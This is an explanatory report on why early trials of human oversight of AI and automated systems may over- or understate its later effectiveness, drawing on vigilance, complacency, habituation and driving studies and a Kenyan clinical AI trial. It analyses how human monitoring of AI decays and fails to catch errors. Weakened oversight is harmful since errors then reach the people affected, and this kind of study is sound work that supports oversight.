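# Why early trials of human oversight may overstate how well it works later

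## What trials of human oversight measure, and how they differ from routine use

Human oversight is the practice of having a person, the overseer, check an automated system's outputs or actions, with the power to reject, change or stop them. Overseers include a radiologist reading an AI-generated report, a caseworker reviewing a computed risk score, and a programmer deciding whether to accept code from an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own). Organisations use overseers to catch automated systems' mistakes. Lawmakers have also begun to require oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act obliges developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively.

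Before relying on overseers, an organisation may run a pilot, a limited first deployment meant partly to test how well the oversight works. If the results look good, routine use follows, with ordinary staffing, caseload, funding and supervision. Overseers may behave differently once that happens. Someone who caught most of the errors in a six-week pilot might catch few two years later, or might have become better at the job.

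The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), calls human oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm, so having a person present is not enough. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they divide the work into monitoring and intervening. Both must succeed. An overseer who notices a wrong dose but has no authority to change it cannot prevent the harm, so a test that measures only whether people spotted the error will overstate how well oversight works.

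### Output checking and flagging

Human oversight takes two forms, and the same statistic can mean opposite things in each. In output checking, a machine produces something and a person decides whether to approve it. In flagging, a person makes a decision, the machine raises an alert if the decision looks wrong, and the person decides whether to act on the alert. For example, a doctor might prescribe two drugs that interact badly, see a warning on the screen, and decide whether to change the prescription.

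In flagging, the machine is supposed to catch the person's mistakes, whereas in output checking the person catches the machine's. The person still has to judge whether each alert is right. A "wrong output" here is a mistaken alert, which a doctor catches by dismissing it. Clinicians call any dismissed alert an override, whether or not the alert was right, so a high override rate could come from careful doctors with a poor tool or from doctors who have stopped reading the alerts.

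Many real systems fall in between, because the machine recommends a course of action before the person has decided anything. For most purposes, these count as output checking. The EDPS warns that if people accept a recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even though a human formally made it.

### Catch rate, false rejection and override rate

Three rates describe how an overseer handles a system's outputs. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer stops or corrects. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects or changes. The override rate is the share of all outputs that the overseer rejects or changes. The first two come from signal detection theory, the study of how people distinguish a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and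 Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs.

If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate, then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

When errors are rare, *e* is small, and even a large change in the catch rate has little effect on the total. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and two overseers each wrongly reject 1% of the 9,800 correct ones. The table compares the results when one overseer catches 60% of the errors and the other catches 20%.

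| | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 120 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 80 | 160 |
| Correct outputs wrongly rejected | 98 | 98 |
| Override rate | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Share of rejections that were right | 55% | 29% |

Missed errors double, from 80 to 160, while the override rate falls by less than one percentage point. A manager could easily attribute that drop to chance or to a change in the incoming cases. If the false rejection rate also rose from 1% to about 1.8% over the same period, the override rate would not change at all. This matters because the override rate is easier to collect than the catch rate. The system logs overrides, but measuring a catch rate requires somebody to know which outputs were wrong, for example because they planted known errors.

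False rejections deserve as much attention as misses. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, points to research in which overseers introduced errors into outputs that had been accurate or fair. In the worked example, suppose that every false rejection turns a right answer into a wrong one. At a 60% catch rate, the overseer fixes 120 errors and creates 98, so the total falls from 200 to 178. At a 20% catch rate, the total rises to 258, and the organisation would have done better with no overseer. Real false rejections often do less harm than this, since a rejected output may go to a colleague for a second look, but when the machine is usually right, they can still cancel much of the benefit of oversight.

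### What trials usually observe

Most trials are too short and too artificial to show much about how these numbers change. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026. About three quarters (206) took place in a laboratory or used written case descriptions, and the other 68 took place in the field. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, and the median number of decisions per person was 28. All 274 trials exposed at least one person to the algorithm more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lasted after the assistance stopped.

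This was a rapid review in which an AI tool did the screening and one person corrected the data, so the exact percentages may be slightly off. The trials also tested whether an algorithm's help improves decisions, which is related to, but different from, whether people catch its errors. Still, 28 decisions is very few. At the 2% error rate in the example above, a person making 28 decisions would see about half a wrong output on average. To measure a catch rate in a session that short, researchers have to pool many people or make errors much more common than in ordinary work.

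Other reviews also find that studies often differ from routine use. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 papers that introduced systems combining people with large language models. Only two had deployed the system and studied how people used it in real life, and only five had more than 30 participants. About a third of the studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) covers used a simulated AI instead of a real one. Longer studies exist but tend to be small. For example, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Langer and Baum, 2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant.

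Regulatory tests might not show how well oversight works in routine use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a possible compliance test in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while assessors record whether the overseers detect and correct its errors. It adds that nobody has settled how often to repeat such a test.

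Wang and Baiocchi split the total effect of a tool at any given moment into the sum of two parts. The immediate effect is the change in results when a person first receives the tool. The habituation effect is the difference in results between a person who has had the tool all along and one who has only just received it. On the first decision the habituation effect is zero by definition, so a very short pilot measures little besides the immediate effect. A tool with a positive immediate effect and a larger negative habituation effect would look helpful in the pilot but do harm later.

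Some later changes have nothing to do with exposure to the tool. For example, staff gain experience, the mix of cases shifts, and budgets tighten. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of habituation.

### Why a pilot could look too good

Several features of pilots could inflate their results. People tend to pay attention to a new tool, and this novelty effect fades as the tool becomes familiar. Overseers who know they are being studied may check more carefully, which researchers call the observation or Hawthorne effect. Extra money and coaching give overseers training, quick technical fixes and someone to ask when an output looks odd. Hand-picked sites and volunteers bring in managers and staff who already want the project to work. Light caseloads leave time to read each output properly, whereas Gaube and colleagues note that productivity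 targets in ordinary operation can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Measurement in a short pilot may also stop before habits form.

The best numbers on how much such features could matter come from outside AI. Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020), in *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases*, matched pilots of childhood obesity programmes with 39 later, larger trials of the same or similar programmes. In one pair, a researcher trained in physical education taught the pilot lessons, while ordinary classroom teachers taught them in the larger trial. Where the larger trial dropped such expert delivery, the measured effect shrank by about 0.33 standard deviations. It shrank by about 0.35 where the pilot had given extra support to the people running the programme, and by 0.34 where the pilot had been shorter. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and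 0.5 a medium one, so losses of this size could cancel a modest benefit.

The effect barely changed (a fall of 0.02) in pairs where the larger trial kept the expert delivery, which makes the finding more persuasive. This suggests that the experts accounted for much of the early success, and that the shrinkage was more than the usual fading of lucky first results. The comparison is observational, though, and some pilots had several of these features at once. A less representative audience made no clear difference, but only three pairs had that problem, so this is weak evidence that hand-picking participants is harmless. Teaching children to exercise is also very different from catching a machine's errors, and there is no good reason to apply the figure of a third of a standard deviation to oversight. The study does give a reason to ask which supports in any pilot will still be there later.

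### Why a pilot could look too bad

A pilot can also understate how well oversight will eventually work. New users may not know what the tool is good at or where to find the information they need. Wang and Baiocchi call this a "burn-in" period, in which assistance makes decisions worse at first but repeated exposure corrects the problem. A pilot that ends during burn-in could lead an organisation to abandon a tool that would have helped.

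Early software is also often faulty. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which initial mistakes made people sceptical of the algorithm, so they relied on it too little in later decisions. The pilot then partly measures distrust of a version that the developer may since have fixed. Some learning also takes longer than a pilot allows, because overseers need to see a fair number of the system's errors before they know what these look like. Wang and Baiocchi describe "calibrated reliance", in which people gradually agree with the algorithm more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong, so catch rates rise and false rejections fall. This probably requires people to find out fairly soon whether they were right, and in many jobs they do not.

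### Two directions of drift

Performance can get worse after a pilot in two opposite ways. People may drift towards accepting everything, usually through automation complacency, which means checking a system less than its error rate warrants because it is usually right. They may also drift towards ignoring the tool, which is a form of reversion, a return to earlier habits after a new tool or rule initially changed behaviour.

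An overseer who accepts everything has a catch rate, a false rejection rate and an override rate of zero. A doctor who dismisses every alert has an override rate of 100% and a perfect catch rate, because the doctor rejects the mistaken alerts along with the correct ones. So a catch rate means little without the false rejection rate beside it. A measure of overall benefit has a similar weakness, because a decline could come from accepting too much or rejecting too much, and the remedies differ. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing the people involved to find out which it is.

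Less checking can still raise average accuracy. Wang and Baiocchi model a person who agrees with an algorithm more and more often, whether or not it is right. For a yes-or-no decision and an algorithm that is correct with probability *μ*, each percentage point of extra agreement changes overall accuracy by 2*μ* − 1 percentage points. With a system that is right 98% of the time, that is a gain of 0.96 points, even as the person stops catching errors. But an average treats all errors alike, and organisations often employ overseers to catch the rare error that does serious harm.

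The case for checking less is stronger if the system has improved. *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical medical tool that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, overseen by doctors who diagnose 80% correctly, and asks how often the doctors could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A rising approval rate would justify less checking only if reviewers have rationally updated their trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing code from AI agents, lists this as one of three possible explanations for such a rise. The others are that a growing backlog pushes reviewers towards approval, or that they have slipped into approving by reflex.

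It is hard to tell from the logs whether a system is making fewer errors or its overseer is catching fewer of them. Suppose a software update cuts the number of wrong outputs among the 10,000 from 200 to 50. If the overseer still caught 60% of them, 20 errors would get through, and the override rate would be about 1.3%. If there were no update and the catch rate fell to 20%, 160 errors would get through, but the override rate would be nearly the same, at 1.4%. If both changes happened, 40 errors would get through, half as many as before either change.

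## Why people check less closely with repetition

Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how attention fades during repetitive checking and have found several causes. Some take effect within minutes, while others build up over weeks. Most of the experiments used radar displays, image searches or security warnings rather than AI outputs, so applying their findings to human oversight takes some judgement.

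### Losing focus within a session

British radar observers searching for German submarines on long wartime flights missed more signals the longer they watched their screens, despite extensive training and an obvious reason to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. The National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when he had people watch a simulated radar display for two hours, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments reproduced it. The decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

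A person can start missing signals for two reasons. They may become less sensitive, meaning worse at telling signals from noise, or they may demand stronger evidence before reporting anything, which psychologists call a more conservative criterion. Researchers can tell the two apart because a more conservative criterion also reduces false alarms. According to the National Academies, the decline in detection often comes from a change in criterion, perhaps because people learn during the session how rare signals are. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals in quick succession.

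The decrement also depends on the task. In some experiments with 6 to 36 possible signal sources, performance barely declined over several hours, although people still missed signals. Many overseers, unlike Mackworth's subjects, open a case, read it and decide. The classic decrement probably matters most for people who watch a continuous stream, such as live video or the road ahead of a self-steering car.

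### Complacency

Unlike the vigilance decrement, which can occur without automation, complacency arises because a machine seems to be handling the job. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine detected system malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant, either low or high, in some conditions and switched between low and high every ten minutes in others. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures when that share was constant than when it switched.

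When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Complacency therefore seems to be more a choice about where to direct attention than a result of tiredness. People with several things to do neglect the one that seems to be going well without them. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed later research and also concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, and that neither expertise nor simple practice removes it.

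Both results suggest that a pilot could make oversight look more effective than it will be later. Overseers with a light caseload during a pilot are closer to the participants who only had to monitor. A new system that its developers are still adjusting may also be unpredictable enough to keep people alert, then become more consistent once the pilot ends. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, warns that clinicians who review AI outputs could become less vigilant if the AI rarely makes mistakes. This warning is a reasonable extrapolation from older research on automation, but it is not evidence about clinicians using AI.

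### Missing errors because they are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that other researchers have since found the same pattern in searches for driving hazards, weapons in luggage and tumours.

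The problem may be worse for unusual kinds of error. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those in fewer than 0.15%. An overseer might therefore reliably catch an AI system's common mistakes but miss most of its rarest ones.

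Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on experts at work. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. Fourteen radiologists shared the work without knowing which cases were part of the study. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a test session of about three hours. The radiologists had missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work, but only 12% of the same cancers in the test. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six readers in the test.

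The two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer. In the test, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients, which would make the gap harder to explain without rarity. However, people may also try harder when they know someone will score them. The combined effect of these differences is still useful for interpreting pilots, because many tests of oversight are also short, openly observed and full of errors. A pilot like this test would have shown a catch rate of 88% for a group that caught 70% in its daily work.

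It is less clear why rarity has this effect. The usual explanation is again that people need more evidence before they report a target. The radiologists did raise somewhat fewer false alarms in ordinary work (20% of healthy cases, against 27% in the test), though that difference could be chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a coloured letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the 1,420 searches, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The evidence relies on people's own reports, and searching for a letter is duller than most professional work.

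The cause matters because someone who has deliberately become stricter needs different help from someone who is daydreaming. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as difficult to mitigate, although the 2025 motivation study found that intrinsic motivation reduced it. If so, enthusiasm could temporarily raise the catch rate of a pilot's first volunteers.

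### Tuning out warnings over days and weeks

Habituation is a weakening response to something repeated many times. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked it for longer than earlier studies, which had mostly used single sessions. In the first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner on five consecutive days and looked at 40 computer security warnings, four times each per day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed colour, gained a symbol or moved. The average number of points on which participants' eyes settled fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent the overall decline.

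In the second experiment, students installed and ranked three phone apps each weekday for three weeks, using an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to reject any app that requested one of four forbidden permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and had passed a quiz on those four. The 102 students in the analysis saw about five of these screens a day, and roughly a third of the screens contained a forbidden permission. The share of those that students rejected, which is much like a catch rate, fell from 87% to 64% over the three weeks.

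The average covers two groups with very different results. The rejection rate fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

None of the apps was dangerous, so students may have sensibly concluded that the warnings did not matter much. That could explain some of the decline, but not the gap between the groups, because both had the same harmless experience. Changing the warnings' appearance prevented about two thirds of the decline, which suggests that inattention caused much of it. The students may also have done better than ordinary phone users would, since they had recently studied the rules and risked losing course credit if they broke them too often.

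People may also habituate to an important warning by seeing many unimportant ones. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, found that habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings that resemble them. Making the warnings look different from the notifications, or making users respond to them differently, reduced this carryover. This may matter for software developers, whose AI agents can ask for permission many times a day in identical boxes.

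### Drivers supervising a car

Partly automated driving is closer to human oversight, because the driver supervises a machine and must step in when it fails. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, ran a field trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which ten volunteers each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system controls speed and steering, but the driver must still watch the road. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) found that the longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel.

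In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed those drivers as group A and added groups B and C. The table shows the percentage of motorway driving time that drivers spent on distractions involving their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

| | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
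| Group A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the second half of the trial they were more distracted with it. A two-week pilot with either group would therefore have given the wrong impression. A pilot with group C would have given a very different result, because its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They drove more on motorways, used the automation far more, had training that emphasised its benefits, and had cars with newer software. The trial cannot show which of these made the difference.

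The numbers for groups A and B come from very little driving. In weeks 3 and 4, the ten drivers in group A used Pilot Assist for a total of one hour, and those in group B for a total of about 36 minutes. The rise in overall distraction was statistically significant in group B but not in group A. But group A took both hands off the wheel much more often (6.2% of the time, up from 0.5%), while group B almost never did.

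In the 2024 analysis, the odds of drivers taking both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist were about 10 times higher than in the first two weeks with the system, and about 17 times higher than in manual driving during the same weeks. A correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) instead describes drivers as 17 times as likely to do this after a month as at the beginning.

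Distraction also doesn't show that a driver would miss a failure. The researchers did not stage failures to test whether drivers would notice them, and a driver may choose quiet moments to eat. Experience with automation does not always make people relax, either. Reagan and colleagues cite a study by McDonnell and colleagues in which drivers, after six weeks of practice, had a higher mental workload with partial automation than when driving manually.

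### Being watched

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies, nearly all in health research, designed to measure whether being studied changes people's behaviour. Twelve found a statistically significant effect. In the eight studies where people were observed or knew they were being studied, the odds of the measured behaviour were 1.21 times as high on average (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.41). If this applied to an overseer who normally catches 60% of errors, being watched would raise the catch rate to about 64%, with a plausible range of 61% to 68%.

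That would be a modest distortion, and even this average may be too high. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, pooled 15 later studies and found an odds ratio of 1.41. But among the eight stronger studies, the odds ratio was only 1.04, which is compatible with no effect.

The average effect of observation is a poor guide to any one job because the effect varies widely. Hand washing in hospitals is a useful comparison because it is a repetitive safety task that staff can skip when nobody is looking. Berkhout and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Purssell and colleagues in which the estimated effect of observation on hand hygiene ranged from −6.9% to 65.3%. The results varied too much for Purssell and colleagues to combine them. Direct observation tends to have the largest effect, and the observer's authority also matters.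 A manager standing beside a caseworker could therefore change the caseworker's behaviour much more than a research team that quietly collects logs.

### A model of reasonable checking

Some decline in checking is sensible. Suppose a check takes 1 minute and always finds any error, and catching an error saves 50 minutes of later work. If the overseer believes that a share *p* of items are wrong, they should expect a check to save 50*p* minutes on average. That is more than the minute spent checking only if *p* is above 2%.

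Now suppose that the overseer begins by expecting one error in ten items. After *n* items without an error, the estimate falls to:

*p* = 1 / (10 + *n*)

If an overseer's initial expectation is equivalent to having seen ten items, one of them wrong, the estimated error rate falls to 2% after 40 more items without errors, and the overseer stops checking. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs.

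People have more reason to keep checking when they are being watched. If the embarrassment of missing an error in front of an evaluator would feel as bad as losing 200 minutes, checking remains worthwhile until the reviewer's estimate of the chance of an error falls to 0.5%, which takes 190 clean items.

| Clean items so far | Estimated error rate | Checks if unwatched | Checks if watched |
|---|---|---|---|
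| 0 | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 3.3% | Yes | Yes |
| 40 | 2% | No | Yes |
| 100 | 0.9% | No | Yes |
| 190 | 0.5% | No | No |

In a 40-item pilot, either overseer would check every item. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review was even shorter. A longer pilot would not necessarily help. If evaluators watched for 150 clean items, the overseer would check every one and stop as soon as the evaluators left.

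Stopping can also be a mistake that the overseer never discovers. If the true error rate is 5%, checking is worthwhile, but there is a 13% chance (0.95 to the power of 40) that the first 40 items are all correct, so about one unwatched overseer in eight would stop at that point. People who no longer check find no errors, so they can go on believing that errors are rare unless complaints or audits reveal otherwise. Finding one error early would raise the estimated error rate to 2 / (10 + *n*) and keep the person checking until item 90.

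The overseer may also gain less from catching an error than other people do. If a wrong decision takes up 50 minutes of the overseer's time but harms an applicant by the equivalent of 5,000 minutes, checking is worthwhile for society at error rates as low as 0.02%. Even a diligent, rational overseer would stop checking far too early.

Several of the experiments fit this model. The radar research suggests that people become more conservative as they learn how rare signals are. In the flight simulator, participants who had no other task gave up almost nothing by checking, and they kept doing it well. When the automation's reliability kept changing, a run of good performance was a poor guide to how it would perform next.

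Rational choice does not explain all of the results. In the scanner experiment, attention partly recovered overnight although the risk had not changed. A purely rational checker would also have no reason to read a warning more carefully because its colour had changed, and mind wandering is not a calculated decision. These results suggest that people reduce their checking partly by choice and partly without meaning to. Better information about errors and their consequences could help with the deliberate part, but the unintentional part may need breaks, varied displays or fewer prompts.

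### From minutes to months

The model counts items instead of days. Forty items could take a content moderator a morning, but could take several months for a doctor who rarely uses a diagnostic tool. The experiments cover much shorter periods than most routine use.

| Effect | How long the studies followed it |
|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Minutes to several hours |
| Complacency | Four 30-minute sessions |
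| Misses of rare targets | Mostly single sessions; the mammography study compared two settings and did not track change |
| Habituation to warnings | Five days and three weeks |
| Driver distraction | Four weeks |
| Observation effects | Mostly short periods; two studies found effects beyond six months |

The two longer observation studies relied on self-reports, and neither shows whether overseers would get used to an observer who stayed. The recent trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed do not show this either, since few tracked change over time.

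Extending the short-term trends would be risky. In the app-store experiment, when the warnings always looked the same, each additional one cut the odds that a student would reject a forbidden app by about 2.7%. If that had continued for six weeks instead of three, the rejection rate would have fallen to about 15%. But students might equally have settled at around 50%, or become careful again after one bad experience with an app.

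## AI decision support in Kenyan clinics and the coaching that came with it

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI tool in two large studies of real patients. A month into the first study, managers began coaching clinicians to act on the tool's warnings, and the clinicians' behaviour changed within weeks. Penda is therefore a useful case for examining how much of a trial's result comes from the support given to a tool's users.

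Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a one-year internship and treats patients without a doctor in the room. The tool, AI Consult, uses a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o) to check the officer's notes during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. When the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to the model, which returns one of three colours. Green means no concerns. Yellow means moderate concerns, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer then decides whether to change anything, and if they do, the model checks the record again and returns a new colour.

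AI Consult is a flagging system, and clinicians can go wrong by following its bad advice or ignoring its good advice. Ignoring good advice was the more common problem at Penda, since most of the advice was good.

### An earlier version that clinicians had to ask

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024, and it gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months, with repeated training and support from colleagues. A one-month pilot would have suggested that few clinicians wanted the tool. Some clinicians told the researchers they had been sceptical at first or had feared that it would replace them.

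Clinicians who used the tool did not always act on its advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked for the tool's most detailed advice. In 62% of these visits, the clinician changed nothing in response. Often nothing needed changing, but in 362 visits clinicians kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice. In 118 visits, the advice removed or reduced a risk. The advice therefore made patients safer in only about a quarter of the visits where it could have.

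In another 115 visits, the advice was potentially harmful. Clinicians ignored it in 48, a catch rate of about 42%, and followed it at least partly in the other 67. They seem to have been more willing to follow bad advice than good, perhaps partly because a clinician can "follow" some bad advice by doing nothing. When the researchers re-examined the cases that reviewers had rated most serious, they found that most involved omissions, such as advice that endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes.

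These figures probably reflect ordinary behaviour fairly well, because the reviewers worked from old records and nobody was assessing the clinicians at the time. They also help explain why Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically.

### The 2025 study

Penda gave the automatic version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", in which the model still read the notes and recorded a colour but the clinicians saw nothing. This let Korom and colleagues count the red alerts that the comparison group would have received.

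The first month was an induction period, with some initial training but no further effort to change how clinicians worked. The main period began on 1 March and lasted seven weeks. The paper reports 39,849 visits across the whole study, although its table of patients adds up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

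The reductions were mostly smaller during the induction month. The table shows them with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | Reduction, induction month | Reduction, main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

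Some of the differences between the two periods could be chance. A rough calculation from these intervals gives a p-value of about 0.04 for history-taking, 0.07 for treatment and 0.18 for diagnosis, and the effect on investigations went slightly the other way. The physicians agreed with one another only moderately. They rated the notes without seeing the patients, so a clinician who wrote fuller notes could have received a better rating for the same care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

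### What changed when the coaching began

Penda's managers mainly tracked the "left in red" rate. This is the share of all visits, including those that never triggered a red alert, in which the model's last response in at least one category was red. Early in the induction period, the rate was 35 to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the alerts were leaving problems in the record about as often as clinicians who did not. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found that most were sound, and concluded that it needed to change how clinicians responded to them.

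From March, a "peer champion" in each clinic coached colleagues, and branch managers explained what the tool could and could not do. Training sessions went through real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care. Penda also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their colleagues', which surprised many of them. It publicly recognised those who used the tool well.

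Part of the coaching was about working habits more than the alerts. Some clinicians had been finishing their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, when it was hard to act on an alert about the prescription. Coaches asked them to write notes during the visit instead.

The left-in-red rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed near 40% in the comparison group. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) calls the coaching programme "strikingly effective".

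### Evidence that clinicians learned

The left-in-red rate seems to have fallen both because clinicians corrected more of the problems the model flagged and because they made fewer of those mistakes to begin with. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the model's first response was red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35%. In the comparison group, it stayed between 45% and 50%.

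By a rough estimate, about half of the improvement came from fewer initial alerts and half from more corrections. At the start, about 45% of visits began in red and about 37.5% ended in red, so roughly five in six stayed red. If that proportion had not changed, a fall in first alerts to 35% would have lowered the left-in-red rate to about 29%, but it fell to 20%. The estimate assumes that visits that ended in red had also begun in red, which will not always be true.

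Learning of this kind would help in routine use, because a clinician who has stopped making a mistake would avoid it even if they later ignored the alerts. Korom and colleagues also found the decline when they looked only at treatment alerts, and some clinicians described the tool as a way to learn.

A less encouraging possibility is that clinicians learned to write notes that the model would rate well. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the comparison group. Physicians who graded the visits found 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, found 22% fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that writing for a model could explain this gap. It cannot easily explain the whole effect, since the physicians found fewer errors too. But neither study tested whether clinicians kept their new habits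 without the tool.

### How much of the result came from coaching

The timing suggests that coaching mattered a great deal and that better alerts alone were not enough. Clinicians had the alerts for a month and mostly carried on as before, even though the alerts seem to have improved before the coaching started. In the first two weeks, while Penda was still adjusting the model's instructions, clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated. In later weeks, that fell to between 4% and 7%.

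But Penda was also fixing the software. Staff who sat in on consultations during the induction period found that alerts often arrived late because the system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some early red alerts may not have appeared at all. An infant with a fever and low blood oxygen died during the induction period after the model produced several red alerts, and Penda could not determine whether the clinician saw them.

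The comparison group can rule out that the rate fell because Penda made the model less quick to return red, since that would have lowered the rate in both groups. But faster, more visible alerts and growing familiarity with them could only have helped the AI group, because only those clinicians received alerts. The drop from about 40% to 20% therefore combines the effects of coaching, repairs to the alerts, and practice, and the study cannot show how large each was.

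As part of the coaching, managers tracked clinicians individually and ranked them against their peers. Clinicians knew this, so some of the improvement may have come from being watched and would last only as long as someone checked the scores. Personal feedback might also have improved care without any alerts. Penda could have tested this by having coaches discuss left-in-red rates with half of the clinicians in the comparison group, since shadow mode already produced a rate for each of them. Another group with alerts but no coaching would have shown the effect of the software alone.

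The main result compares clinicians who had both alerts and coaching with clinicians who had neither. A clinic network that installed the same software without the coaching should probably expect results closer to those of the induction month, perhaps a little better if the software worked properly from the start. It should also plan for longer visits. The median visit was 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and busy clinics may struggle to find the extra time.

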